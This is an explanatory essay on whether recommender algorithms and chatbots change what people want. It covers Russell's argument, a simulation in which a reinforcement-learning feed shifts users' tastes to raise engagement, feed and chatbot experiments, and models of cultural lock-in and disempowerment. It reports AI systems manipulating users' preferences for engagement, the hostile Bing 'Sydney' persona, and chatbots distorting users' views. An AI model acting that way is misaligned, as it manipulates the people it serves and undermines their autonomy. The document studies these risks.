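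Russell's later statements vary in confidence. In an essay on the control of AI, he writes that these algorithms will "learn to manipulate humans" and that this "may" be contributing to polarization. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, he says they have already learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He also admits that nobody outside the companies knows what the algorithms are doing to society, because the companies don't share their records of trillions of clicks and swipes a week.

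### A simulation of the incentive

Russell helped to build one such model. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated people whose tastes were directions on a circle, like compass bearings. Each item in the feed also had a direction, and a person valued it more the closer it was to their own. The probability that someone chose item x was

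P(x) ∝ (share of x in the feed) × exp(β · match between x and the person's taste)

As in the choice formula from the first section, β measures how reliably people choose what they like best. The simulated people all started with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers made people most predictable if their tastes were near 270 degrees, where β was 4, with a smaller peak near 80 degrees, where β was only 1. At each step, people moved towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, while partly holding on to the ones they had.

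The researchers then trained one algorithm to maximise immediate engagement and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximise engagement over the long run. The long-run algorithm moved people's tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. Its engagement score was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the short-term algorithm. But people had come to enjoy a feed they would originally have found worthless. When the researchers valued the same choices by people's original tastes, the long-run algorithm scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99.

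A third algorithm also aimed at long-run engagement, but the researchers gave it credit for items that people would have valued with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed from a random feed. It scored 6.21 by people's original tastes. Its engagement was 5.28, about 30 percent lower than the unrestricted long-run algorithm's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

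The simulation shows that the incentive can exist and that a standard learning method can find it, but not how common the incentive is. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the algorithm would act on the incentive, and they gave their simulated people changeable tastes from the start. They also say that their "preferences" are closer to a momentary liking for some content than to long-term preferences, and further still from a ranking of futures.

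People adapted to whatever the short-sighted algorithm showed them, so it changed them too, though less. Evidence that a real feed changes its users therefore doesn't show that its algorithm learned to change them because doing so increased clicks.

Real platforms seem to meet the necessary conditions. Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, often with reinforcement learning, and mention work at YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, Facebook's early algorithm optimised clicks, likes, comments and total time on the site. To find out whether such algorithms act as Russell fears, a company would have to give some users an algorithm that optimises long-term engagement and others one that optimises only immediate engagement, then check whether the first group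 became more predictable. The published experiments discussed below instead tested how people are affected when their feed changes.

Click records alone wouldn't show whether preferences had changed. Suppose a man likes posts about football and posts about immigration equally. If the share of immigration posts in his feed rises from 20 to 60 percent, the formula above implies that the share of his clicks going to them will triple, even though his tastes haven't changed. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour can also create preferences, so the extra clicking might eventually make him care more about immigration. Researchers would have to ask him whether it had.

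### Switching the algorithm off

*The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* describes an early experiment on a real platform that measured something closer to mood than to preferences. In the study, published in 2014, Facebook employees and academics removed emotionally positive posts from some people's feeds and emotionally negative posts from others'. The emotional language these people used shifted to match their feeds.

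Political views bear more directly on what kind of society people want. During the 2020 American election, Meta worked with independent academics on several large experiments. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet over three months, there was no significant change in how polarized their views on political issues were, or in their "affective polarization" (how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other).

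The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that two related experiments did not reduce polarization. One showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the results show the limits of trying to reduce polarization by changing people's feeds.

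These findings count against the idea that people keep their current views only because a feed's algorithm keeps reinforcing them. They are weaker evidence about how people formed those views, because most participants had presumably used the standard feed for years, and three months without it may be too short to undo its effects.

### Switching it on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off for users of X, formerly Twitter. They recruited American users in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. At the time, users could choose between a chronological feed and one arranged by X's algorithm, and about a quarter of the participants were using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they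 had used before. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of the group that stayed.

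Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which agrees with the results from Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had changed which accounts people followed. It showed people more posts by political activists and 58 percent fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would therefore still see much of what it had introduced her to.

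If this explanation is right, a person's new opinions might persist without any lasting change in her, only because the activists she follows keep repeating them. Researchers could test this by also removing the accounts she had added and asking for her views again some months later. The researchers in this study surveyed people before the seven weeks and once at the end.

Personality may also help explain the difference between switching on and switching off. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than the rest. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for personality, and people who pick their own settings may also react differently to what they see.

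Most of the questions concerned opinions about current events. For example, whether people find an investigation of Trump acceptable depends partly on what they believe he did. Ranking policy areas by importance is closer to a preference about the collective future, but a ranking can also follow from a belief, such as that crime is rising. The experiment did not change people's party allegiance or affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that these deeper identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

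The results don't show that the algorithm had learned to make people predictable, either. Conservative posts may have attracted more clicks that summer, or the company may have wanted to promote them. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company.

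Feelings towards opponents seem to respond more quickly when researchers design the feed themselves. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment that used a browser extension to move posts up or down X's feed if they expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy. This changed users' affective polarization. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users reported how they felt after each tweet they read. Tweets chosen by the platform's algorithm left them feeling warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. It is unclear how long these effects last, and people can become angrier at their opponents without changing their minds about what kind of country they want.

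### Talking to a chatbot

A feed selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write each reply for one person. It can also influence people without trying to persuade them, which Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) set out to test in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas in which values conflict. An example of such a dilemma would be whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner wants to stay. Each participant gave advice on three dilemmas in turn and filled in a questionnaire about values each time.

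For the second dilemma, some participants spent up to ten minutes discussing it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The rest read a fixed text that combined considerations from all three. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or arguing for any value. People who talked to a chatbot still gave more weight afterward to personal goals, relative to obligations and the welfare of others, than people who read the text. The increase was mainly in self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power.

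The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. That would move an average person to between the 64th and 70th percentile of the readers, a much larger shift than in the X experiment. But the difference had almost vanished by the end of the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

Values help people rank whole lives, so this questionnaire comes closer to measuring preferences over futures than most of the political surveys. The short duration suggests that the conversations changed which values people had in mind, and Rahman and colleagues interpret the result this way. Someone who has just discussed a friend's promotion for ten minutes may rate ambition more highly for a while. The effect sizes are also uncertain because the groups averaged only 50 people. Still, three products moved people in the same direction, and people's impressions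 of a chatbot did not predict how far they moved.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and others in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgments. Their judgments changed, and the effect lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect. Longer conversations have also durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Before chatbots, psychologists found that a single 30-minute exercise aimed at particular values could still have detectable effects four weeks later.

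These studies changed different things. A conspiracy theory is a belief, and someone can stop believing it without wanting a different future. A moral judgment about one case is closer to a preference, but people can reverse it because they notice a fact they had overlooked. Of these examples, the 30-minute exercise is the best evidence that a brief experience can change general values for some time, but it did not involve AI.

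People may also persuade themselves while they write. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues had people write about a debated question with the help of a language model that favoured one side. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, both the texts and the opinions the writers reported afterwards leaned towards the model's side. Later research found that most people did not notice the influence and that warning them made little difference. Suggestions also changed attitudes more when they came from an interactive assistant than when they were presented as fixed text. These experiments measured attitudes to particular issues soon after writing, so they do not show whether years of writing with such an assistant would change the kind of society someone wants.

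Rahman and colleagues also cite research in which messages written by language models durably persuaded many people on political matters. A choice that requires giving something up, such as a donation, would be stronger evidence of a changed preference than a questionnaire answer, but it would not be proof. If a chatbot persuaded a man to give money to a famine charity, he may have wanted the hungry to be fed all along, and the chatbot may only have convinced him that his money would help.

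### Could small effects add up?

A sceptic can make a good case from these results that AI systems do little to change what people want. Seven weeks of a new feed moved opinions by about an eighth of a standard deviation and did not change party allegiance. The conversations that weren't meant to persuade had lost their effect by the next task. Most adults return to roughly their earlier views after a few years. Spouses, colleagues, churches and television may also push them in other directions, and if they use several AI systems, those may push against each other.

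Russell's answer is that people meet these algorithms hundreds of times a day. Whether so many small pushes add up depends on how quickly each one fades. Let x be how far a feed has moved someone from where she would otherwise be, d the push she gets each day, and f the fraction of x that fades each day. Then

x tomorrow = (1 − f) × x today + d

and x eventually levels off at d/f. Suppose the daily push is 0.01 standard deviations. If a tenth of the effect fades each day, x levels off at 0.1, and a seven-week experiment would observe almost all of it. If only a hundredth fades each day, x rises towards a full standard deviation, and after seven weeks it has reached just 0.39. A single survey at the end of an experiment can't tell these cases apart. Several surveys during the experiment, and a few more after it, could.

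Age is another reason to be cautious about generalising from these studies. The participants in the X experiment were about 50 years old on average, and those in the chatbot study were all adults. The panel surveys and Kaiser and colleagues' training trial in Uganda suggested that preferences are probably easier to change in young people. None of these experiments shows how a chatbot affects a 14-year-old who asks it for advice every evening. She may be forming her first views on marriage, work and children, and so have fewer settled views to return to.

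The strongest reason to doubt the small estimates is that an algorithm can affect people who never see its feed. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes how people who want attention repeat whatever the algorithm rewards. Politicians and journalists want attention too. Suppose this makes public debate angrier and raises everyone's hostility to the other party by 10 points on a 100-point scale, while a person's own feed adds only 1 more point. An experiment that switches some people's feeds will find an effect of 1 point, because the people it compares them with have also become 10 points more hostile. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same criticism of the 2020 election experiment, which could not capture how ranking changes what people post. Twin studies similarly miss the effect of anything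 that all the families in a country share.

This objection shows that the total effect could be larger than the experiments suggest, but it is not evidence that it is. Wages, migration and political parties, among other things, also changed as social media spread. A better test would resemble the study of Brazilian soap operas. If a company introduced a new ranking method or AI assistant in some regions a year before others, researchers could compare the regions' whole populations, including people who never used it.

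To find out whether AI systems change what people want for the future, researchers would need to ask about more than current politics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports an experiment with 9,386 social media users that tested five ways of ranking posts, four of them designed to reduce polarization. Its ten main outcomes include polarization, empathy, mental health and political knowledge. The experiment also measured support for partisan violence, which is probably the closest it comes to a preference about how society should be. Researchers could add questions about how many children people hope to have, or whether they would like to live alongside AI that has feelings, and ask the same people again a year or two later.

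## Which futures become more likely if AI helps to form preferences?

Nobody has measured whether talking to AI systems for years changes people's preferences about the future. If it does, the likely result depends on where those preferences come from.

If preferences about the future were mostly innate, people's aims would stay within a stable range, and AI would mainly affect how many of those aims they achieved. A mother in 2150 might have machines that cure her daughter's illness in an afternoon, but she would hope for much the same things as a Roman father did.

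Even then, the world could change a great deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, points out that people with different aims agree on many goods because those goods serve almost any purpose. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about fulfilling her wishes both value health. With much more powerful technology, the first might choose a life of constant bliss with hardly any wishes, which the second would consider wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect people to become able to change their own nature. If people could edit their innate drives, those drives would no longer keep their aims within a fixed range.

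Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that much of what people want comes from their culture, and that many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If preferences are mostly cultural, whoever or whatever supplies the culture shapes people's aims, and an AI system that supplied most of a child's culture could in principle teach her to want almost anything.

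The evidence on infants, twins and migrants better fits a mixture, in which people are born with drives but learn from others much of what those drives aim at. If so, it would be hard to raise a generation that enjoyed pain or didn't mind losing its children, but much easier to change which careers, family sizes or political systems people admire, because a drive for approval like the one Byrnes describes could attach to any of them.

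An innate drive doesn't always protect people, though. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companions can easily supply limitless affection, patience and understanding, which few people can get from others. If a companion's approval feels like a friend's, whoever decides what the companion approves of can direct the drive.

Existing culture can also limit AI's influence. Jansson (2026) argues in *The dynamics of cultural systems* that people filter and alter new ideas according to how well they fit the ones they already hold. For example, attitudes to abortion and stem cell research both tend to depend on religious belief. A chatbot that praised small families might therefore persuade few people in a town where religion, inheritance customs and house sizes all favour large families.

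### Adding AI to the transmission model

A small extension of Bisin and Verdier's model shows how much could depend on the way companies train AI systems. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't come from their work. In the original model, a child who does not take on a parent's trait copies a random adult. Suppose that with probability a she copies an AI system instead, and that the system displays the trait in a share m of cases. All parents succeed directly with the same probability d. The share of people with the trait in the next generation is then

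q' = dq + (1 − d)[(1 − a)q + am]

which simplifies to

q' = q + (1 − d)a(m − q)

If d is 0.3 and a is 0.2, (1 − d)a is 0.14, so each generation closes 14 percent of its distance from m.

In a hypothetical country, 80 percent of people want large families, and an AI system supplies 14 percent of what children take on. The system displays a preference for large families only 30 percent of the time, and its makers never change this. The share of people who want large families falls to 73 percent after one generation, 67 percent after two, 54 percent after five and 41 percent after ten. It takes more than a century to fall halfway to 30 percent, but it keeps falling towards that level, so the system ends up setting the country's preferences despite supplying only a small part of what children take on. If the system supplied a smaller part, the fall would be slower but would still approach 30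 percent.

If the makers instead keep retraining the system to match what people currently want, m equals q, the pull disappears, and 80 percent of people go on wanting large families. That share also stays the same if each family's assistant displays only the parents' own preference, but children then take after their parents more. A child whose parents want a small family would come to want a large one 45 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent without AI.

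The model unrealistically assumes that all parents try equally hard. Parents who want large families might notice what the system was teaching and try harder. To keep their share at 80 percent against the fixed system, they would have to raise their direct success rate from 30 to about 59 percent while other parents stayed at 30 percent. The model also leaves out genes, wages, friends and changes of mind in adulthood. A child may understand what a chatbot recommends and not want it, or may admire a footballer far more than any chatbot.

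A real system also doesn't have a single value of m for each trait. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) got different answers from an early Google language model by slightly rewording a question about the importance of family.

Researchers have some data from real people on whether AI entrenches existing views or makes cultures more alike, though most of it concerns what people write rather than what they want. The claims that culture could drift away from human interests, or that better reflection could bring people together, rest almost entirely on argument.

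### Entrenchment

A chatbot trained on people's opinions repeats them to other people, whose later opinions help to train the next chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could lead to lock-in, where a set of values or beliefs becomes very hard to change.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person has evidence of her own and never speaks to the others. She tells the system what she thinks, and the system combines everyone's views. She then treats its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains her own opinion. She has therefore counted her evidence twice, and the next round starts from the inflated result. Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each person's view and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. The group fails to reach the right answer,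 however much evidence it collects, if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, the condition holds if both weights exceed 0.1. If both were 0.05, the left side would be 0.25, and everyone would eventually find the right answer. Qiu and colleagues caution that large populations don't automatically meet the condition, because people may give less weight to a poll of five million strangers than to one of five friends.

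Because the unknown quantity in this model has a correct value and a preference does not, the result applies most directly to beliefs that influence preferences, such as beliefs about whether parents of six children are less lonely in old age.

The researchers also used 100 copies of a small language model to simulate opinions about society. Each copy played a person with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. In every round, another copy, presented as an expert, summarised everyone's opinions, and the simulated people revised their own. One of the four topics was whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the group's opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence about the world, so their agreement is unsurprising.

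The data from real people come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues picked out the concepts in users' messages that concerned morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after new versions arrived, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

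This falls short of showing lock-in. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why variety dropped. People may have started using the chatbot for a narrower range of tasks, and a person can mention religion less often in messages without caring less about religion.

Personal assistants might entrench values in another way, by holding people to their own past. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, work at Google DeepMind and model a population in which everyone has an assistant. Let V be a person's values, M the assistant's picture of those values, and E the values that would serve her best in current circumstances. Without the influence of other people, the model reduces to

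change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how quickly the person learns from her circumstances, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her. When w is 0.05 and her circumstances suddenly change, she closes half the gap in about 14 simulation steps without an assistant. With an assistant that pulls hard and updates slowly (α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1), she needs about 80.

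If circumstances stop changing, her preferences eventually catch up with them. The assistant's picture of her catches up too, and its pull vanishes, as it does in the transmission model when m matches q. The equations therefore describe a delay more than a permanent lock-in. But the delay can spread to institutions. Suppose laws adjust to public values as quickly as people adjust to their circumstances. According to Tomašev and colleagues' formula, society then changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. If everyone also has an assistant for which α equals λ, the fraction drops to a third.

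These results come from simulations that use no human data and leave out generational replacement, since nobody in them is born or dies. The model also treats keeping up with circumstances as an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues concede that if society were moving towards fewer human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect those rights.

### Whose culture does AI pass on?

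If companies train their systems mostly on text from a few cultures, m may be close to what those cultures prefer. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study by Durmus and others which found that language models' default answers were closer to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries than to opinion elsewhere. They also cite research which found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the models' answers did.

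Writing experiments show that this can affect users. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which autocomplete suggestions led Indian participants to adopt American writing patterns. They accepted 25 percent of the suggestions, while Americans accepted 19 percent.

A model made in the region may not solve the problem. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) reports an experiment in which Indian participants wrote essays without help, with suggestions from GPT-4o, or with suggestions from Sarvam-M, a model developed for India. Sarvam-M often suggested Western or globalised references and preserved Indian writing styles no better than GPT-4o did. Telling Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user did not improve the results, although this test involved only 104 essays by 26 people.

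Writing style is also different from preference. A woman in Chennai can describe a festival in American phrases and still want her grandchildren to celebrate it. The co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that writing with an AI assistant can change people's opinions, but researchers would need to test whether years of writing with an American-sounding assistant make people want a more American future.

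The values a system displays can also differ from those of its makers' culture. Johnson found that early GPT-3 sometimes altered or inverted the values in texts people gave it. When she compared a language model's answers with the World Values Survey, they did not always lean towards Western opinion. Its answers on whether it would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of people in the Netherlands. AI could therefore make societies more alike without making all of them more American.

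### Steering by firms and governments

Companies can shape an assistant's values rather than leave them to the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their systems should behave, including character traits such as honesty and curiosity. When Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed set of developer values to their model, the assistant mixes the user's values with the developer's, and its influence on the user no longer disappears.

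Suppose that circumstances favour a value of +1 for one group and −1 for another, the groups have no contact, and the developer chooses a neutral value of 0. If the developer influences people as strongly as their own learning does, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. The developer has then halved the difference between the groups without favouring either.

Better evidence that people's preferences can be steered comes from before chatbots. For example, China's new textbooks changed students' stated political views. A government that controlled a nationwide AI tutor could change its lessons without printing books or retraining teachers, and could adapt them to each child. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture. They add that a state funded by taxes on AI profits, and no longer dependent on its citizens' work, would have less reason to represent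 them. Companies that gain from replacing workers could also use their wealth to increase public support for doing so. These predictions are based on incentives, and no country yet gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits.

Competition between AI systems could limit steering. If children use one system that always displays a trait and another that never does, and copy both equally, m is only 0.5 overall. A government that allowed only one approved system would remove this limit. If families could choose, many might pick the system that already matched their views. Competition would then preserve variety between families but give each child less exposure to other views.

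### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome that nobody would have to plan. They treat ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread, some by benefiting the people who hold them and others by exploiting them. Until now, every variant has needed human carriers, and a culture that badly harmed its own members tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. This limited the harm a culture could do, although ideologies have still driven people to genocide.

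AI systems could weaken that limit by creating, selecting and passing on ideas themselves. In Bisin and Verdier's model, a trait that no adult has cannot return, because q' is zero whenever q is zero. In the version with AI, q' is then (1 − d)am. If the system displays the trait half the time, 7 percent of the next generation acquire it, although no adult had it. The same mechanism could revive a lost craft or a persecuted religion, but it becomes dangerous if the ideas that spread best through machines are bad for people.

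Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from the start of 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of later models' training data. A few lines of instructions could then make Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, behave similarly. Machines could easily reproduce the pattern, but it did little harm, and it still relied on people, who spread it because they found it fascinating.

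Kulveit and colleagues reason that AI might speed up cultural change so much that people have no time to develop cultural "antibodies", such as a habit of distrusting fake videos. In a milder outcome, human culture would flourish but have little influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach more people, but which remain marginal within modern states. In a more extreme outcome, AI systems would produce culture mainly for each other, and people would no longer understand or benefit from it.

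*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions such scenarios because they assume that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. Chip factories and power stations depend on stable governments and skilled workers, so a society that was failing its people might also struggle to build better AI. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI systems would by then do most of that work, and that the economy might be growing fast even as people lost influence over it.

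*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched real chatbot conversations for signs that AI was disempowering users. It found evidence of actual distortion of a user's view of reality in 0.048 percent of conversations, and of a user's actions in 0.018 percent. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean 48,000 cases daily. The study detected no actual distortion of users' value judgments, which is some evidence against the idea that chatbots already noticeably overturn many people's values. A drift over decades would be harder to detect, because no single conversation would need to change anyone noticeably.

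### Could better reflection lead people to agree?

More hopefully, AI could help people think more carefully, and they might then come to want similar futures. Some moral disagreements, such as those over legalising euthanasia, may come from different expectations about the consequences. AI advisers could supply evidence, point out errors in reasoning and suggest arguments that nobody has thought of. In Russell's terms, much of this would be preference update rather than preference change.

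Societies have shown signs of convergence in the past. The World Values Survey, cited in the Forethought essay, shows societies generally moving from traditional to secular values, and from a concern with survival to self-expression, as they industrialise and later turn to knowledge work. Most countries that are not democracies now pretend to be, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this trend shows people discovering better values. If China had had the industrial revolution, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be more authoritarian. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies. If so, they could lose that advantage once human labour has little economic value.

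Pressure to conform can produce agreement too. The American government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. This fits Mackie's suggestion that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously.

Further reflection might even make people disagree more. The Forethought essay compares reflection to walking. If two people set off from the same spot in directions that differ by 5 degrees, they are less than a metre apart after 10 metres but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. People have done little moral reflection so far, and in future they may rely on AI advisers that different companies have trained in different ways. But the comparison assumes that nothing bends the paths back towards each other. Better arguments might do so, as might the dislike of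 pain that nearly everyone shares.

Even if people agreed, they could agree on something bad. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and persuading others, which chickens cannot do. People might also design digital minds that never complain, however badly someone treats them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, conclude that a near-best future is very unlikely by default. They see another route in which people partly agree, and groups that still want different things compromise and trade. MacAskill's personal estimate was once that a future in which humanity survives would on average achieve less than 1 percent of its potential value. His personal estimate is now between 5 and 10 percent.

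It would also be hard to tell whether people agreed because they had reflected or because AI had homogenised or steered their views. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people from several cultures to AI advisers trained on different values. If people moved towards the same view whichever adviser they had, better reflection would be a plausible explanation. If they moved towards their own adviser's view, any worldwide agreement might only be the result of everyone using the same system.

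## Which preferences should an AI system serve when preferences can change?

"Do what the user wants" is an incomplete instruction for an AI assistant whose help can change what the user wants. Suppose Ruth is 20 and lives in a village where girls don't go to school, so she grew up expecting to run a household. Her brother has set up an assistant on the family phone, and she talks to it every day. When a free evening reading class opens nearby, the assistant mentions it, and Ruth says she wants no schooling. Should the assistant drop the subject?

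Ruth may be mistaken about her own preferences. Russell notes that some preferences rest on experience and others on supposition, prejudice or fear of the unknown, and he thinks a tactful robot could help by pointing this out. Ruth has never sat in a classroom. If one evening there showed her that she had always liked puzzling things out, that would be preference update, because she would have learned something about the preferences she already had. Preference change requires no such discovery, and Russell's extreme examples of it are drugs and brain surgery. A year of classes would probably involve some update and some change, and the assistant would hear her answer go from no to yes in either case.

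### Earlier or later wishes?

Preference update poses few problems for Russell, since a machine can keep learning about Ruth's preferences as she learns about them herself. Preference change is harder. Should the machine serve the preferences she has when she decides, or the ones she will have afterwards? Doctors already face this question with patients whose wishes about treatment change once they are seriously ill. In Greek legend, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors onto the rocks, so he told his crew to plug their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said later.

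Most people would side with the earlier Ulysses, who knew that the song would take away his judgment, but many would side with the later patient, who now knows what the illness is like. So when a person held a preference can't by itself determine whether to serve it. What happened between the earlier and later preferences seems to matter more.

Russell's puzzle about why anyone would choose to acquire a preference she now rejects also applies to Ruth. But it assumes that she only ranks a life with schooling against a life without it, and has no view about how she might come to rank them differently.

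### Can a machine leave preferences alone?

The simplest rule would forbid machines to change anyone's preferences. Russell calls this "completely impossible", because a useful machine changes people's experiences, and experiences change preferences. Suppose Ruth, who can't read, asks her AI assistant to stop mentioning a reading class. If the assistant complies and reads her letters aloud whenever she asks, it removes one of her best reasons for learning to read. Obeying her could reduce her interest in the class more than arguing against it would.

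Russell therefore proposes that machines learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which processes may change their preferences. One example is the view that people end up with better preferences after travelling widely, joining a community that explores many moral traditions, or spending time alone to think. A person who does these things doesn't know in advance what she will come to want. Russell calls such processes "preference-neutral" and compares going through one to running an experiment. He adds that a neutral process isn't necessarily a good one, and gives the example of hitting oneself on the head, which few people expect to improve their preferences. A wish for a particular result is not a meta-preference in this sense. Someone who says she would like to stop wanting so much cake, for instance, already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the ability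 to act on that preference.

Russell concedes that some people will strongly disagree with the label "neutral". Suppose six girls from Ruth's village spent a year in the city and five came back wanting to study. Ruth's father could then predict what a year in the city would do to her, so by Russell's definition it would no longer be neutral. As people learned more about the effects of travel and debate, fewer processes would count as neutral.

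Russell could answer that astronomy lessons also have a predictable result, because they supply good evidence, and that a process is acceptable if it works by giving people experience and reasons. This seems a better test than unpredictability, but it isn't neutral either, because a community that values obedience or separation from the outside world may reject it. Ruth might reject it too if she grew up believing that girls should keep away from other ways of life. An assistant that consulted her meta-preferences would then find that they agreed with her father's.

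Some of Russell's suggestions are modest, such as giving every high-school student the chance to live for a few months in at least two other cultures. He is warier of reforms meant to make people care more about others and feel less sadism, pride and envy. He finds it tempting to use machines for this but urges "extreme caution" about engineering preferences on a global scale. Yet he later worries that people will let machines do everything for them, and he proposes a cultural movement to reshape preferences towards autonomy and ability. He acknowledges that this too would mean engineering human preferences globally, perhaps with the help of superintelligent machines. He therefore doesn't rule out such engineering, and he leaves open who could be trusted to do it.

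### Preferences that shrink to fit

Philosophers were discussing people like Ruth long before AI assistants existed. Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to fit the available options. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to be content with what one has, since the fox doesn't notice that its preference is changing.

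The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. People with little hope of a better life may learn to want little, because constant longing would make them more miserable. A government or AI system that measured only how well people's wishes were satisfied could then conclude that Ruth was doing fine.

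Critics call this way of thinking paternalistic, because it lets an outsider overrule a woman by declaring that her preferences are not really her own. Ruth may have good reasons for saying no. Perhaps the class would anger her father, and nobody nearby employs women who can read. In that case she is making a sensible choice among bad options, though she might still prefer a life in which she had gone to school. An assistant might learn this by asking her why, but would miss it if it assumed that her "no" did not reflect her own preferences.

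Nussbaum replies that we should protect what people are able to do and let adults decide whether to do it. On this approach, Ruth should have a real chance to attend the class, without threats from her family, but she may turn it down. That answers much of the charge, since nobody makes her study. But somebody must decide which chances everyone should have, and Ruth's father might include a good marriage and leave out schooling.

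Russell has a similar worry about nudges, which arrange choices to steer people, for instance to get employees to save more for retirement. Each nudge relies on a particular idea of a better life. He prefers aids that show people the long-term consequences of their decisions. By that standard, an assistant that described to Ruth her life with and without reading would be better than one that enrolled her by default and let her cancel.

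### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a way to take both the earlier and the later person into account. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that someone who faces a decision should use a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves:

value of an option = w₁ × past value + w₂ × present value + w₃ × future value

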